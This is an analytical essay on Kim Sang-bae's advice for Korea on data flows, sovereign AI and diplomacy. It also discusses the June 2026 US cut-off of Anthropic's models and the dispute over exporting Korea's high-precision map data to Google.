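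The United States used that freedom in a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025. The rule limits access to Americans' sensitive data by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and by people and companies tied to them. It bans some transactions, such as selling the data to a Chinese buyer. It allows others, such as hiring a Chinese supplier who could see the data, only if they meet security conditions. Most of the restrictions apply only above a set volume, which is 1,000 devices for precise location data and 100 people for human genomic data. Certain data about government personnel and sensitive sites is restricted in any amount. These volumes put figures on Kim's first threshold, the change from quantity to quality.

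The United States therefore no longer promotes free data flows as a general principle. It still wants them among partners and objects when those partners burden American companies. This is stronger evidence for Kim's 2023 claim that platform states raise barriers to data than for the contrast in his earlier chapter. The United States and China now differ mainly in how they decide which transfers to restrict. The American rule names six countries and leaves most other transfers alone. Chinese law starts from the kind and quantity of data, so it can require a security assessment even when the recipient is in a friendly country.

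## What does he say Korea should do about data flows and AI training data?

Korea does business with both the United States and China, so data barriers on either side can hurt its companies. In the last part of his December 2024 lecture, Kim says Korea should develop its own AI from local data and build domestic platforms, and should use diplomacy to make up for its size. He discusses the diplomacy in far more detail than the data.

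### Why home-grown AI is not enough

Kim begins with Korea's strengths. He ranks it sixth in the world in AI technology and in the top ten for AI talent, and counts it as one of only four countries with their own search engine. He also calls it the only country with a word processor in its own language other than Microsoft Word. That is an exaggeration, since Japan has Ichitaro and China has WPS Office. Lee Kwang-suk (2026), in *소버린 AI 시대, 우리가 기억해야 할 것들* (What We Should Remember in the Age of Sovereign AI), recounts that the Korean program's maker ran into financial trouble in the late 1990s and was going to give the program up in return for investment from Microsoft, but a nationwide campaign by an angry public saved it.

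Kim says that Koreans use AI very little and that many specialists leave the country. He also discusses the government's September 2024 plan, which aimed for 15 times as many of the latest GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and 65 trillion won of private investment by 2027. He argues that Korea has to go beyond such self-strengthening (자강), because AI is a "game of scale" (규모의 게임) and the capacity to build domestic AI and platforms isn't enough to win it.

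Kim Sang-bae does not quantify the gap, but Kim Kyung-jin (2026), a former member of the National Assembly, does so in *AI 주권, 흩어진 GPU로는 지킬 수 없다* (Scattered GPUs Cannot Protect AI Sovereignty). He estimates that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta plan to invest about 725 billion dollars in 2026, or more than 1,000 trillion won. The Korean science ministry's AI budget for 2027 is 9.4 trillion won, less than one percent of that amount.

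Kim Kyung-jin wants the government and companies to set up a joint company that would pool money, chips, data and staff to train one national model. He cites Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon, who said that 10,000 advanced GPUs in one place would be enough to attempt a model on the level of Anthropic's Mythos. The government has secured 35,000 GPUs, but Korea's chips are scattered among telecom companies, platforms and research institutes. If Bae is right, scale is less of an obstacle to building one model than Kim Sang-bae thinks, but Korea would have to repeat the effort for every new generation.

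### What "local data" means

Kim Sang-bae's only advice on training data is a phrase on a slide about digital statecraft, where he says Korea should acquire its own AI capacity based on local data (로컬 데이터 기반 자체 AI 역량) and build its own platforms. One reason is that he sees platforms moving from open ecosystems toward closed monopolies. The other is national security. He says AI weapons could decide future wars, and that a country also needs AI to deal with cyber attacks and disinformation.

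The phrase could refer to Korean-language text, the records of Korean factories and hospitals, or anything people produce on Korean platforms. Kim doesn't say who should control this data, whether people must consent to its use or whether developers should pay copyright holders. His advice to Korea doesn't cover public datasets, data exports or localization. He doesn't seem to have addressed these questions in later columns or interviews either.

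His position therefore doesn't support keeping Korean data in Korea. Training a model on local data is a different policy from keeping that data local. A Korean company can train on Korean newspapers even if OpenAI does the same. A ban on exporting the newspapers' archives might hinder OpenAI, but it would not give the Korean company any more data to train on.

The Korean government has had to be more specific. On 27 August 2026, the science ministry and a public agency released 29 training datasets, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026). Five teams had built them with 15 billion won of public money in the first round of a contest to develop a national AI model. The datasets hold about 1.56 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In theory, that could train a model with 70 to 80 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as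 it learns. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so Korea's shortage of scale extends to data.

According to a column in 헤럴드경제 (Herald Business), the state will also give the contest's final winners more than 200 billion won for data, GPU rental and staff. The column says the security purpose of sovereign AI is to keep data that bears on national security from leaking abroad, which is more specific than anything in Kim's lecture. Owning a large domestic platform evidently doesn't guarantee a winning model, since Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs Korea's best-known search engine, is already out of the contest.

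In July 2026 the government announced a National Data Basic Act, which it aimed to pass by the end of the year, and a single system for supplying public and private training data. According to Shin & Kim's *정부, 2026년 하반기 경제성장전략 발표* (2026), it also plans a shared space for medical data, where participants would agree on who gets access and how to divide the profits. All of this could count as what Kim Sang-bae calls building AI on local data, but his phrase doesn't help in deciding whether a hospital should put its patients' records into such a system.

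### Diplomacy to make up for size

Kim's brokerage diplomacy (중개외교) is about the gap between closed and open AI. Google and OpenAI, his examples of closed AI, keep their leading models on their own servers and sell access. Meta and Alibaba, his examples of open AI, had released models that others could download and adapt. Kim wants Korea to look for niches between the two and develop platforms for applied AI. A Korean company might sell shipyards a planning service that works with either kind of model.

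The open camp includes both an American and a Chinese company, so this is not quite mediation between Washington and Beijing. Politics could still close the niche. In the same lecture, Kim notes that governments restrict Chinese language models on economic security grounds, so a service built on Alibaba's model could suddenly lose customers.

Kim wants solidarity diplomacy (연대외교) to place Korea between rich and developing countries. His examples are sovereign AI and models for smaller languages, and he talks about bringing countries, especially in the Global South, to Korea's side. Korea has something to offer because its companies have built large models for a language few people speak outside the peninsula. But a country that replaces an American model with a Korean one still depends on a foreign supplier. The offer would be more attractive if the partner country could run the model itself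 and keep its own data, terms Kim doesn't discuss.

Under norm diplomacy (규범외교), Korea would propose rules that both Western and non-Western countries could accept. Kim suggests a balance between regulation and innovation, efforts to narrow the AI gap between countries, and a vision of "AI peace" that goes beyond AI security. Korea could promote these ideas by hosting international conferences, such as the summit on military AI it held in Seoul in September 2024. Kim makes no proposal on cross-border data flows, though one would fit well here.

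In a December 2023 essay, Kim had already complained that Korea's government and industry were both fixed on the home market and missing what was happening in the rest of the world. He wanted them to think more seriously about how platforms exercise power and about the model of the platform state. He doesn't spell out what this implies for data, but a Korean platform that expands abroad has to move its customers' data between countries, so it would suffer if other governments copied a strict Korean rule on data exports.

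That essay and the longer 2023 article it is based on, in 국가전략 29(4), are part of Kim's shift from networks to platforms. He explains in the essay that the older middle-power strategy had Korea look for niches (틈새) and solidarity (연대), which suited a more cooperative world.

A year later, though, he was recommending niches and solidarity again. He could reasonably reply that Korea would now have its own AI and platforms to bargain with, and that some of the niches lie between companies rather than states. But he doesn't explain why rival camps that demand loyalty would leave room for a broker.

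In the abstract of their 2026 article, Kim and Shin Seung-hyu again call for both stronger AI capacity at home and a new strategic position between the United States and China. Government policy puts more emphasis on domestic capacity. The goal of the national AI action plan of February 2026 is to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Most of its twelve strategy areas, such as computing, talent and AI models, concern domestic capacity, and a "global AI initiative" comes last.

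### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by blocking every user in the world, Lee Gu-soon (2026) reports in *'AI 주권'시대...K-AI 생태계 구축 전략 시급* (The Age of "AI Sovereignty"). The Korea Internet & Security Agency and several Korean chip and telecom companies lost access overnight. They had been taking part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Kim Kyung-jin writes, and the US government lifted the control after 18 days.

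Lee Kwang-suk gives a different account in a column published on 2 July. He dates the order to 15 June and says it came after a partner company got around Fable 5's safeguards, which made American officials fear that China or others could use the model for cyber attacks. He also says Washington lifted the order only in part, for trusted foreign organizations on American territory. The earlier date is more likely, since three other writers give it. Kim Kyung-jin's October column is also better evidence of how the episode ended, because he wrote it months later.

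The June 2026 cut-off comes close to the "AI affair" that Kim Sang-bae had asked about in 2024. In the Huawei case, Washington asked its allies to give up Chinese technology, whereas this time it took American technology away from them, so siding with the United States did not protect Korea. In his lecture, Kim describes a "backfire effect of containment" (봉쇄의 역효과), by which American sanctions drove China to build its own AI ecosystem. Lee Kwang-suk observes that the cut-off strengthened the case for technological self-reliance in Korea too.

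The episode is good evidence that depending on a foreign model is risky. An agency responsible for protecting Korean networks lost a security tool because of a decision in another country. A Korean model would have reduced that risk but not removed it because, as Lee points out, Korea would still need Nvidia's GPUs, advanced chip production from TSMC in Taiwan and machinery from the Dutch company ASML.

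The cut-off is much weaker evidence about data flows. The order concerned who could use the models, and none of these accounts mentions a leak or seizure of Korean data. A bank that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access even if it kept every customer record in Seoul, while a bank that ran its own model could have carried on even with its records stored in Virginia. Korean training data would have helped only if a developer had already used it to build a model good enough to serve as a replacement.

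Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI, comes close to Kim's idea of brokerage when he argues that *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* (Ito, 2026). For example, a company with an open model on its own servers could have switched to it in June, because nobody can withdraw a copy the company already holds. In *What are the minimum requirements for sovereign AI?*, Im (2026) is more concerned with what the state must be able to run in a crisis, and wants Korea to secure control in core areas such as defense and finance. Kim's advice would be easier to act on if he had set similar priorities.

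### Free flows, legal control or citizens' rights?

Some participants in the Korean debate think the country already controls data too tightly. In his part of *US-ROK Data Policy* (Cory and Park 2024), Nigel Cory points to several areas where Korean rules are stricter than American ones and hinder digital trade. He argues that Korea could relax them, in line with like-minded trading partners, and still protect privacy and national security. Park Nohyoung, in his, thinks Korea has already moved in this direction. The 2023 changes to its privacy law made transfers abroad easier while keeping protection high, and a new principle of reciprocity is meant to encourage other countries to raise their standards.

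Cory's case for alignment depends on the partners wanting compatible rules. The United States abandoned its global proposals for free data flows in 2023, so Korea could relax its rules and get little in return. His argument is stronger for ordinary commercial records than for data that could expose military sites.

Yoon Seok-bin, a professor at Sogang University, objects to judging data sovereignty by who owns a company. In *데이터 주권, 올바른 질문을 던져야 한다* (Data Sovereignty: We Must Ask the Right Question, 2026), he notes that foreign technology companies hold 70 to 80 percent of Korea's private cloud market and that most large Korean companies run their operations on software from the German firm SAP. He says nobody concludes from this that Korea has lost its data sovereignty, because what matters is how those systems encrypt the data and which legal controls apply. He was responding to a bill in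 preparation that would require a review before any merger likely to send large amounts of personal data abroad.

Yoon is right that a foreign owner can have better security than a Korean one. But ownership also affects legal control, because the CLOUD Act covers data that American providers store in Korea. Encryption solves that problem only if the Korean customer holds the keys. It would not have helped users in June, when the provider's nationality was what mattered.

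Lee Kwang-suk thinks the debate overlooks the people who produce the data. In his view, Korea's leading AI companies promoted sovereign AI to win public money and looser regulation, and some of its advocates now hold key government posts. He says the campaign treats citizens as a source of training data, and he wants them to consent to this use, share in the profits and have a say in what kind of public model the country builds.

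Kim Sang-bae's advice is about Korea's position among states and companies, and it doesn't address Lee's objection. A national model could meet Kim's goals even if its developers never asked anyone for permission. Lee also warns that a model of standard Korean could push aside regional dialects and migrants' languages. Kim hopes Korea can champion smaller languages abroad, and the same principle would apply to those within Korea.

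### Who may take the map abroad?

Google's request for high-precision map data is a concrete case of the conflict between local control and openness. Google wanted to take a digital map of the whole country abroad for its map service. The map has a scale of 1:5,000, so one centimeter represents 50 meters. The Korean government refused several times in a dispute that goes back to 2007.

*AI 시대, 한번 넘긴 지도는 돌아오지 않는다!* (In the AI Age, a Map Once Handed Over Does Not Come Back) (Kim Min-ho, 2026) reviews a book by Kim In-hyun that argues for tight control. Kim In-hyun runs a Korean geospatial company, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome. His main point is that exporting the map is irreversible. Once a foreign company has trained an AI model on the map, it is hard to trace how the model uses what it learned, or to correct it.

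That objection is serious for military base locations and terrain, which change slowly. It is weaker for shops and roads, because a foreign company would need regular updates, which Korea could withhold if the company broke its terms.

Kim Min-ho writes that by July 2026 the government had moved from refusing the export to allowing it on conditions. Lee Kwang-suk describes the data as "refined", which presumably means officials removed sensitive details. Neither lists the conditions. Kim Min-ho also summarizes the book's comparison of other countries. The United States opens its federal map data but filters out what affects security, and Japan uses a set procedure to decide what to release. China controls the data from the start and dictates where foreign companies put their servers. A conditional permit brings Korea nearer to the Japanese approach.

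Kim Sang-bae's lecture could support either granting or refusing Google a permit for the refined map. The map is local data, and keeping it in Korea might help Korean platforms build AI suited to Korean streets. But his complaint about the home market counts against a policy that mainly shelters domestic map companies. A permit could satisfy both concerns if it let Google use the map for navigation but required separate approval before Google trained AI models on it. Korea would then need a way to check how Google used the data on its servers.
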